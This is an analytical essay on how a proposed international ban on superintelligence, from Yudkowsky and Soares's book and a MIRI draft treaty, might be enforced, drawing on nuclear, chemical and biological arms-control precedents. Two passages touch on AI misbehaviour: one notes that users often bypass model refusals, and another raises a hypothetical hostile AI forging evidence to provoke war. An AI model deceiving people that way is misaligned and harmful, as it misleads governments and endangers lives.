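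Training runs would provide another way to detect restricted research. Under the MIRI report's proposal, developers of medium-sized runs could use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method in a submitted run would be evidence of such research.

Scher and colleagues think penalties may need to be severe. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. But they expect most of the effect to come from ordinary incentives, because most researchers want a legal job and the respect of their peers. Domestic rules could start with funding and publication.

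Yudkowsky and Soares make the same bet in *Why a research ban?*, a page of the book's supplement. They guess that a law against publishing new AI algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent" of people and nearly all companies, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. They admit that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. The number of people left undeterred depends on the group the figure covers. It would be five out of 5,000 company researchers, but ten thousand out of the ten million or so people with some technical knowledge of AI.

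### What earlier controls on research achieved

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for secrecy. The act made information about producing atomic weapons secret by default, even when a private person worked it out. Despite the secrecy, the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested an atomic bomb in 1949. In 1954 Congress loosened the rules so that companies could build a civilian nuclear industry.

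The best-known test of the Act came in 1979, when the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. A judge blocked publication for several months. The government dropped the case because similar information had been published elsewhere, and the magazine printed the article. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government may treat a private citizen's ideas as secret from birth.

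The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows American agencies to forbid inventors to publish or even use their own inventions, and agencies have issued hundreds of these orders on patents related to cryptography. Until 1996, export rules also classed encryption as a military item, which Scher and colleagues say held back its private development and use. Encryption is the closest precedent to AI because its methods are also mathematics that anyone can write down. The controls slowed commercial use, but academic researchers openly published the central ideas of modern cryptography in the 1970s.

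Biologists have restrained their own research without a law. In 1974 leading scientists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, they replaced the pause with voluntary guidelines that still ruled out the most dangerous work, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. This shows that scientists will hold back when they think their work is dangerous, but the broad pause lasted only months, and the people who observed it expected to resume. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI researchers would show similar restraint without legal force, given the money involved and how the companies have behaved so far.

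Paying researchers to do something else is the gentlest of the cited methods. In 1994 the United States and other governments set up the International Science and Technology Center, which gave many former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work. Nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have sold their skills. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggests a similar offer for AI researchers. Paying 5,000 of them as much as $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion annually, about the price of 170,000 H100s. That seems affordable, but the offer would not persuade researchers who believe in the work.

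### Objections to restricting research

Free speech is the most serious legal objection in the United States. A rule against publishing banned research would apply to scientists who have never worked for the government or agreed to keep its secrets. The Progressive case left open whether such a rule is constitutional. Atomic secrecy also covers a narrow subject, much of which government laboratories created, whereas universities teach machine learning to undergraduates and companies in many countries use it. Reason calls the book "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress". *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* answers that forbidding one more research programme adds little to state power. This partly answers the general worry about government power, but not the complaint that scientists could no longer publish their own ideas.

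The boundaries of the restricted research are also vague. A technique that lets a medical model learn from fewer scans might let a language model learn from less text, so an exemption for medical work could protect research the ban aims to stop. The draft treaty's third class could also require clearance for brain-inspired computing and older rule-based approaches. Neither text's article on restricted research mentions alignment, although the halt is supposed to give people time to work on it. A method that makes models easier to direct may also make them more useful, and the research division would have to judge such cases one by one. American nuclear officials already make similar decisions, but about a much smaller field.

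Another weakness of a ban on new research is that it can't undo what has already been published. The transformer paper has been public since 2017, and the AI platform Hugging Face had 8 million users in April 2025. The ban would not stop someone from combining known methods, or from training a small model on the answers of a large one. In DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, a small model kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the computing. Some of the yearly gain in the table would therefore continue for a while even if every researcher obeyed.

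Estimates differ on how many people would need to be watched. The supplement says that hundreds or low thousands of people have the necessary skills, while Scher and colleagues say thousands or tens of thousands. Scher and colleagues count 2,708 authors and contributors listed for six leading models, and raise this to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such list. The head of one of Amazon's AI laboratories thought that fewer than 150 people could be trusted to run a frontier project. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and about a million work for the main hardware companies.

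The relevant figure depends on what the ban is trying to prevent. Building a frontier model takes rare skills and large teams, so tracking a few thousand people might be enough to prevent it. Finding a more efficient algorithm may take only one good idea and a modest computer. If so, 70,000 is the better guide, and interviewing that many people once a year would mean about 280 interviews every working day. Scher and colleagues accept that a small group working on a new approach with ordinary hardware could escape notice. Such a group would still lack funding, colleagues and enough chips to test its ideas at scale, and these shortages may hold it back more than the interviews would.

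### When AI systems do the research

A plan to watch researchers assumes that they are human. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that control could become especially difficult once AI can automate parts of AI research. Scher and Thiergart think AI may automate the search for better algorithms relatively early, because that work is mostly standard research and engineering. Progress could then be faster than it is now, and the gap between the treaty's limits would close sooner.

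Whether automation would set off the feedback loop that Yudkowsky and Soares fear depends on the return on research effort, or how well extra effort turns into better methods. In the usual model, according to an Epoch AI author, the loop speeds up if this return is above 1 and otherwise dies out. Published estimates are very uncertain and lie on both sides of 1. Some assume that methods improve only threefold a year, and he thinks a higher rate would make a runaway loop more likely.

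Monitoring researchers would still be useful if AI took over the engineering first and people continued to choose the experiments. Inspectors could keep tracking the few hundred researchers who, according to Scher and colleagues, are commonly thought to be critical to frontier development.

A secret project would be harder to notice, though, if AI agents did most of the engineering. A project that needs fifty engineers gives inspectors fifty people to interview, any of whom could become a whistleblower. With agents, a handful of committed people might be enough, and inspectors and auditors would have fewer chances to catch them through interviews or employment records.

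Hardware still limits automated research. An Epoch AI author notes that automated researchers may get stuck without more computing power for their experiments, although he thinks they might find ways around this. With the large clusters under inspection, a secret group would have at most a few unmonitored chips for both running its AI agents and testing their ideas. As AI does more of the research, the research ban depends more on the chip rules it is meant to protect.

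Companies could also train the models they host to refuse to help with forbidden research, although users have often bypassed such refusals. Companies cannot add refusals to copies of downloadable models that people already have.

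## Acting against countries that refuse the ban

A government outside the ban does not have to give the agency a register or let inspectors check its chips and research, but on Yudkowsky and Soares's premises a superintelligence built there would kill everyone else too. Under the draft treaty and the MIRI report, members first refuse to sell the country chips, then put economic and diplomatic pressure on it, and as a last resort may take what both texts call protective action, meaning sabotage, seizure or military force.

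### Refusing to sell chips

Under both texts, the overseers would normally block sales of AI chips and chip-making machines to a nonsignatory. Members would also need permission to export other advanced chips there. The draft treaty in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies counts a chip as advanced if it is made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, a definition that includes the processors in phones and laptops. The coalition could therefore put pressure on a nonsignatory's whole economy, although neither text says when the overseers should withhold ordinary chips.

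A country that had not signed the treaty could still rent AI chips in member countries over the internet, because inspectors would be monitoring those chips. The notes in the book's supplement suggest that members could end this access if necessary, and even stop the country from using AI models that run abroad.

Governments already use export controls of this kind. Scher and colleagues cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict sales of nuclear technology, and CoCom, through which Western countries controlled exports to the Communist bloc during the Cold War. The controls involve no violence and do not need the target's consent.

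But export controls don't affect chips that a country already has. A country outside the treaty with 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at full speed, roughly 300 times the treaty's training limit. Its chips would wear out or become obsolete within several years, so refusing to sell it replacements would eventually work, but perhaps not in time.

### From sanctions to force

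*Article XII*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists measures that should normally come before force: trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It sets no timetable for them, and members may skip them in an emergency.

Under the draft treaty, a member accused of cheating can explain itself before the council rules. It must acknowledge another member's complaint within 36 hours and give its explanation within five days. If the council then finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective action. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines, hoping that members would wait for a ruling before using force. A country that hasn't signed the treaty has no right to explain itself, although the council may ask it for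 information.

Protective action can mean cyberattacks on a project, seizure of its chips, or military strikes on its hardware and facilities. The two texts set nearly identical conditions:

- There must be credible evidence that a state or another actor is carrying out, or is about to carry out, activities aimed at superintelligence.
- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.
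- The attackers must limit harm to civilians and essential services where practical.
- They may not use the action to take territory or resources, or to change a government.
- They must publicly explain the purpose, the targets and what would make them stop, as soon as security permits.
- They must stop once the overseers confirm that the activity has ended, or once the target has verifiably given up or destroyed its chips.
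- Other members may not retaliate or treat the action as aggression.

Any member may decide on its own that these conditions hold and act, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. Under the draft treaty, a majority of the fifteen council members could find a strike unjustified and call for sanctions against the attacker. Under the MIRI report, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions* instead gives the conference of all its members the power to act against a violator.

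It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Neither article defines credible evidence. The draft treaty treats all unauthorised training beyond its limits as aimed at superintelligence, so training a large medical model could be grounds for an attack. Article XII does not clearly cover a country that merely owns unmonitored chips. But the supplement's notes list the ability to own chips "without a protective response from other states" as a reason to join, which suggests that countries outside the treaty might face such a response if they own chips.

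### Leaving the ban

Article XV of the draft treaty in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The member must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over or disable all its covered chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment, under the agency's supervision. Afterwards it counts as a nonsignatory, and others may use force against it if there is credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence.

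Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties. The terms are demanding for a small country and hard to imagine for the United States, which would have to give up nearly all its AI computing power to leave.

The terms also depend on the cooperation of a government that has decided to leave. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work in practice. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

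They also suggest stronger barriers that their draft does not include. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or members could place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. Any of these would lengthen breakout time more than a notice period would, but each would also let foreign governments disable infrastructure that a country depends on, perhaps during an unrelated dispute.

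### What Yudkowsky and Soares have said about force

In his 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

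The press focused mostly on Yudkowsky's passage about nuclear war. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* described him as asking readers to fear a hypothetical AI catastrophe more than the nuclear war his proposals might cause. The headline overstates what he wrote. He considered an AI catastrophe worse than nuclear war and accepted some risk of nuclear war to prevent it, but he never proposed using nuclear weapons against data centres.

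In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose military strikes only as the last step in enforcing a treaty. In the book's supplement, they admit that strikes are not ideal, and want governments to make their intentions clear beforehand to avoid miscalculation. But they think saving humanity would justify limited military action, and even a war if the other country chose to escalate.

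Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* on 13 April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He condemned such attacks and argued that they could not work, because other companies would carry on. He distinguished them from lawful force, which he wanted to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", so that a government would know how to avoid an airstrike just as a law-abiding person knows how to stay out of prison.

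He also defended his 2023 wording, writing that he had been given one day for the article, that opponents had invented quotations about nuclear strikes, and that a conventional missile would be enough to destroy a data centre. He called the long avoidance of nuclear first use one of the great achievements since the Second World War.

His emphasis has changed more than his position. In 2026 he still thought that fear of a nuclear response should not stop a coalition from destroying a data centre that threatened everyone. The treaty is more restrained than the 2023 article because it requires evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence and puts other measures before force.

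### Whether a clear threat would prevent its use

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that governments will rarely have to carry out a threat that everyone understands, since a rational leader would not start a project that the great powers were certain to destroy. Scher and colleagues agree. They say a treaty could leave the threat unstated, as similar agreements often do, but they state it because deterrence is central to their plan. Writing it down also lets them limit when members may use force.

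Yudkowsky offers two examples of unclear warnings. On one view, Hitler misread the polite language of British diplomats in 1939 and did not expect Britain to fight for Poland. A similar misunderstanding may have led Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait in 1990. These examples are evidence that vague threats are dangerous, but not that clear ones succeed. After the invasion, the UN Security Council gave Iraq a public deadline of 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait, but Iraq stayed and a coalition attacked.

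The second Iraqi case was harder because the coalition was trying to reverse something Iraq had already done. Strategists generally consider it harder to make a government give something up (compellence) than to stop it from starting something (deterrence). A threat against data centres built after the ban would be deterrence. But many countries already have data centres, so in its first years the ban would need compellence too.

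The treaty's wording also weakens the threat, because members "may" take protective action but do not have to. According to MIRI's summary, they need only assist reasonable measures that others take against outsiders, or not impede them. A reckless leader could therefore hope that every member would leave enforcement to someone else. To make force as predictable as Yudkowsky wants, the United States and China would probably have to announce what they would do and what would trigger it.

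Critics of the TIME article asked how the United States would respond if China gave it six months to dismantle OpenAI or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. They argued that it would almost certainly refuse, in part because giving in would invite more ultimatums, and that it might also speed up its AI research and hide its data centres. A demand made under a treaty would look less like blackmail because many countries would have accepted the same limits themselves, though a nuclear-armed country that had never joined might not see much difference.

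### A small state with smuggled chips

If a small country had 10,000 smuggled H100s in one building, the treaty would cut off its supply of new chips and let members impose sanctions. With credible evidence that the country was attempting to build superintelligence, any member could seize or destroy the hardware, immediately if time was short.

Intelligence agencies could probably find a site of this size. A reader in an Astral Codex Ten discussion argued that a working cluster is in some ways harder to hide than nuclear weapons, which need no electricity. Once the United States and China had found the site, a joint demand from them would probably be enough. The government could not replace or defend its chips, but it could keep using them under inspection if it joined the ban.

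The book's theory works best in this case, but stopping the country may be unfair. It might want a model to work on a disease that richer countries have neglected, and the states threatening it would include those that trained the largest models. It could ask the council for an exemption but might not get one. The argument for stopping it is that the rest of the world never agreed to bear the risk either.

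### A middle power with its own data centres

If a rich country with 100,000 legally bought H100s refused to sign, the treaty would prescribe the same steps, but the country would have far more time to ignore them. Its chips could finish a very large training run within weeks, so another government that wanted to strike early could call almost any delay an emergency.

Treaty members would probably bargain for a long time. Threatening to withhold ordinary chips would be powerful, since few countries can make their own, but sanctions on a large economy also hurt the countries that impose them, and the target's allies might refuse to take part. A strike would be worse, because it could kill the staff and cut off hospitals, banks and others that rely on the same data center. Sabotage would be more tempting because the attacker could do it quietly, although the treaty would still require a public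 explanation as soon as security permitted.

The most likely settlement is that the country accepts inspectors without formally joining, as Taiwan does for its nuclear facilities. If it refused inspectors, members would have to judge from outside whether its data centres were training a dangerous model or only running existing models.

### A nuclear-armed state

The treaty makes no exception for nuclear powers. Yudkowsky gives the example of North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear weapons. If it built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he would have diplomats tell it "You are terrifying the United States and China" and promise to destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because that would end badly for it. Even if there were some risk of one, he does not think the rest of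 the world should let the ban collapse out of fear.

His prediction is reasonable for a country with a small arsenal facing both superpowers, but a government that thought the strike was the start of an invasion might fire anyway. The treaty's ban on regime change is meant to reassure that government, but it would have to believe the attacker in the middle of an attack.

The threat of a strike is much less credible against Russia, whose arsenal could destroy the attacking countries. Members would probably refuse it chips, impose sanctions and try sabotage, but avoid an open strike. Diplomats' main task would be to persuade Russia to join, and the permanent council seat the draft treaty gives it might help. If the United States or China refused, no coalition would be strong enough to enforce the ban on anyone.

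### Whether the force would be legal

Article XII relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read this strictly, while others also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. Support is much weaker for force against a danger that may develop later. Training an AI is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense, and the government doing it may intend no harm to anyone. The Charter also prohibits threats of force, so even the clear warning that Yudkowsky and Soares want would need a legal justification.

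They argue that the rule should be stretched because nobody would be left to defend themselves once a superintelligence existed. The same reasoning could support an attack on any country that another government considered dangerous enough, so many lawyers want to keep the rule narrow.

An agreement among members that protective action is not aggression may not settle the matter. Koplow (2016), in *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament*, considered a similar idea for a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, in which a new body without vetoes could order military action against a violator. He argued that states cannot bypass the Charter so easily, because Article 103 gives it priority over any other treaty. His objection applies at least as strongly to Article XII, which would let one government act without a vote.

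Treaties generally bind only the states that join them, so a nonsignatory could also object that it never agreed to the limits. In a forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader argued that Yudkowsky's proposal went well beyond a treaty with strong enforcement because it would allow attacks on countries that had not signed. The objection would not apply to members refusing to sell chips to nonsignatories, since no country has a general right to buy them.

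The Security Council offers the best legal route for acting against a country that refuses the ban. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can order sanctions or authorise force against any country, including one that has not joined the treaty. MIRI's summary cites Chapter VII as a precedent for Article XII, but the Charter gives that power to the Security Council, not to individual states. If all five permanent members supported the ban, they could use the Council against other countries, and the treaty would hardly need its own provision authorising force. If a permanent member refused the ban, it could veto the resolution.

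### False evidence and the risk of war

The United States went to war in Iraq in 2003 on bad intelligence. Evidence about AI would often be weaker than evidence about weapons, because a data centre may be running a harmless service. Critics also point out that a hostile AI could forge evidence of a hidden project to start a war between its opponents.

Article XII forbids members from using protective action as a pretext and requires them to publish their reasons. These rules might discourage a dishonest government, but the review would come after the missile strike. Requiring members to seek a council vote or offer the accused country an inspection first, unless even a day's delay was too dangerous, would reduce the risk of error, but it would also give a country with 100,000 chips more time.

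The case for force is stronger the more likely a project is to kill everyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nuclear-armed state's project has a 10% chance of producing a superintelligence, a strike has a 50% chance of preventing this, and a nuclear war would kill half of humanity. If superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, the strike lowers the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points, and it saves lives on average as long as its chance of starting a nuclear war is below 10%. If superintelligence has only a 10% chance of killing everyone, the chance of war has to be below 1%. A person who also cares about future generations would accept a greater risk of war, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

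Yudkowsky and Soares hold something close to the first view, and many of their critics hold the second. Critics of the TIME article add that governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war would also be willing to spend enormous sums on alignment research and on isolating the country from the internet and the chip trade, and that these measures would reduce the benefit of a strike. The weaker premise can still justify refusing to sell chips and imposing sanctions, which would do far less harm than a strike if the fear turns out to be wrong.

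## What nuclear arms control shows about enforcing a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares's best evidence that governments could enforce a ban is that they have restrained nuclear weapons for decades. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that nobody has fought a large nuclear war in the more than eighty years since the atomic bomb was built, although many experts expected one after 1945. Rival governments accepted limits because they feared the same disaster, and inspectors tracked the materials a bomb needs. Only ten countries have ever built one, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have the bomb by the 1970s. Yudkowsky and Soares write that another eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough".

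Scher and colleagues claim less, writing that precedents show that governments can carry out such measures, not that the measures will work. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier draft, Scher (2025) likewise said that governments had done similar things before "to some extent", but that this would not make a ban on superintelligence easy.

### How nuclear inspections work

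The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. It lets the five countries that tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, but forbids them from helping other countries get any. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and every party promises to negotiate towards disarmament.

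The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections, which are known as safeguards:

1. The country signs an agreement with the IAEA that settles the details of its inspections.
2. It declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of its nuclear facilities.
3. Inspectors check the buildings against the designs, and weigh and sample the material. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits.
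4. The inspectors calculate whether anything is missing. If a plant starts with B kilograms, receives R and ships S, it should now hold B + R − S. The operator has to explain any gap larger than the measurement error.
5. If the country has accepted an extra agreement called the Additional Protocol, inspectors can also visit places it has not declared and test dust for traces of secret work.
6. The agency reports its conclusions each year. If its Board of Governors finds that a country has broken its agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

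Most parts of this system have an equivalent in the draft treaty:

| Nuclear system | Draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Most members promise never to build a bomb | Every member promises never to build superintelligence |
| Inspectors track uranium and plutonium | Inspectors track AI chips |
| Countries declare material and facility designs | Countries register all covered chip clusters |
| Visits, seals and cameras | Continuous monitoring at declared sites |
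| Visits to undeclared places | Challenge inspections |
| Access to peaceful nuclear technology | Access to chips, existing models and supervised exceptions |
| Referral to the Security Council | Sanctions, and force as a last resort |
| Three months' notice to leave | Twelve months' notice, and the country gives up its chips |
| Review conference every five years | Review conference every three years |

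Chips are easier to count than uranium powder, but inspectors learn less from counting them. If a government diverts uranium to a bomb, that uranium is missing from its stores, but chips used for forbidden training stay in their racks. Inspectors therefore also have to check how the chips are used, which is the least developed part of the plan.

They would also need far more people. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field last year at over 1,400 facilities, or about ten days per facility. Keeping one inspector at each of 1,000 chip sites all year would take 365,000 days, about 26 times as many. Cameras and meters could replace some inspectors once governments trusted the equipment.

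The IAEA also had thirteen years of experience when the NPT took effect. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledges in the notes to its draft treaty that no such body exists for AI, so members would have to create one and have it working within the treaty's first 120 days.

### Which countries got the bomb

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed having them. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Among the more than 180 countries that joined as non-nuclear states, only North Korea has built a bomb. The treaty is not the only reason, since most of these countries never tried to build one, but the outcome is still better than Kennedy expected.

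North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 the IAEA found that samples from its facilities did not match its account of how much plutonium it had made. North Korea froze production under a 1994 deal with the United States, expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had caught the problem fourteen years before the test, but no government was willing to do what was needed to stop the programme. An attack might have led to a war in which North Korean artillery shelled Seoul.

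In Iraq, by contrast, the inspectors missed the programme. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when Israel bombed its Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. The Security Council condemned the attack, and historians still disagree about whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb or drove the government into a larger secret effort. During the 1980s Iraq worked on enriching uranium, partly at the same complex that IAEA inspectors were visiting. The inspectors discovered the scale of the work only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which extended inspections to undeclared sites. The draft treaty would allow such inspections from the start.

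South Africa built six nuclear bombs while it was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. IAEA inspectors then checked its records and remaining material. This is the best evidence that a country can disarm and prove it, but South Africa disarmed because its government no longer wanted the weapons.

Unlike the proposed ban, the NPT could also begin without two of the five nuclear powers, China and France, which stayed out until 1992. A ban on superintelligence that left out China for its first 22 years would be useless on the book's premises.

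### The Iran deal and the strikes on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and accept closer inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, while a bomb needs about 90%. The limits were meant to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb from a few months to about a year. IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and imposed new sanctions. Iran then enriched beyond the limit, as Vindobona's *IAEA Urges Iran* (2025) recounts. A ban that depends on the United States and China would face the same risk, because a new government in either country could abandon it even if it was working.

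By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to the IAEA estimate in Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). That stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so with further enrichment Iran would have had enough for about ten.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The inspectors left by the end of the month, according to the agency's report, which Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Israel and the United States had earlier used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

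Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran as a precedent for enforcing a treaty by force. The strike shows that a government will attack another country's technology to stop it from building a weapon, but the results since then are mixed. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in September 2025, and Iran cancelled them in November. War broke out again on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear sites. According to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* in Hürriyet Daily News, the IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it had access only to the Bushehr power plant. It could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, though this is not evidence that Iran had done so.

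Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Libnanews reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

Iran's mission in Vienna argues that the country's safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, according to Mehr News Agency's *ايران* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that a deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. But it also reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the sites. The strikes may therefore have stopped enrichment while leaving inspectors unable to say where the enriched uranium is.

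A strike on a data centre could have a similar result. It would destroy the chips in the building, but the government might already have moved other chips and copied the model's weights. After the strike, the government could also expel the inspectors. The draft treaty requires attackers to stop once its agency confirms that the dangerous work has ended, but it does not explain how the agency's staff would get into a country that another member had just bombed.

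Diplomacy has not worked either. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, though Russia, China and Niger opposed the move. Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026) predicts that Russia and China will veto any new sanctions. The draft treaty's council, which has no vetoes, could at least call for sanctions, but the MIRI report's two-country council could deadlock in the same way.

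Inspectors have recently had more success in Syria, where Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in 2007. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026) reports that the agency has settled its open questions about the former Assad government's nuclear work. This took about nineteen years and a change of government, and Grossi credited Syria's cooperation.

### Limits on the largest arsenals

The treaties between Washington and Moscow are the closest precedent for a deal between Washington and Beijing. They began in 1972 with limits on missile launchers, and the START treaty of 1991 restricted each side to 6,000 deployed warheads. The two countries checked each other's compliance without an international agency. Scher and colleagues borrow from this model by letting the United States and China run their own checks. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. In January 2025 it had 12,241,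 nine-tenths of them Russian or American, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

These governments cooperated while aiming thousands of missiles at each other, which is good evidence that a ban does not require trust. But most of their agreements have since ended. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was supposed to last indefinitely, but the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

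The NPT is also under strain. Its members review it about every five years and need unanimity to adopt a final document. They last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026), and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row. Negotiators had already weakened the text by removing a statement of concern about North Korea's weapons and a call for talks to replace New START. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the failure on a deadlock over Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

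The NPT remains in force, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. A failed review conference therefore does less damage than a government that stops complying. The draft treaty's council could also change the training limits without unanimity, so a failed review would not freeze them.

### Chemical and germ weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all 193 of its parties. Its inspectorate visits ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites. The United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in 2023. Syria joined in 2013, but the inspectorate later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

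The draft treaty takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no country has ever requested one under that convention. Governments may fear retaliation, or embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. The draft treaty also makes these inspections harder to start, because it requires a majority to vote for one, while under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The convention's rule would be better for a danger that develops quickly.

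The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows how a ban without inspectors can fail. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty, then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted the programme in 1992.

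Both MIRI texts call for inspectors, so they avoid this treaty's main mistake. But they also rely on whistleblowers, and the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people for well over a decade before one of its leading scientists told another government about it. The programme also counts against the hope that leaders will avoid a weapon that could kill their own people. Its scientists worked on plague and smallpox even though both could have spread back into the Soviet Union, presumably because Soviet leaders thought they could control the risk.

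### How superintelligence differs from a bomb

The NPT let its most powerful members keep their nuclear weapons while others went without, so those members had a privilege to protect. The ban would give no country that advantage. This would remove the complaint of unfairness that has divided NPT members for decades, but also one of the great powers' reasons for enforcing the rules. Scher, like Yudkowsky and Soares, expects self-preservation to replace that reason, because a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a bomb, would kill its owner too.

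Scher and colleagues look for a weapon that governments banned before it spread, and cite the protocol on lasers designed to blind soldiers. They point out that it bans using and transferring these lasers but not developing them. Armies also gave up little, because soldiers had many other weapons.

AI is much more valuable than a blinding laser. Scher notes that companies lead AI development, whereas governments own nuclear weapons, and that making an AI more useful also tends to make it more dangerous. Fuel for most nuclear power stations is less than 5% uranium-235, far below what a weapon needs. No such physical difference separates the permitted and forbidden uses of AI chips. Scher also compares AI with the chemicals that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was about $10 billion, while Nvidia's market value was $4 trillion in 2025. These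 figures measure different things, but the AI industry has far more to lose.

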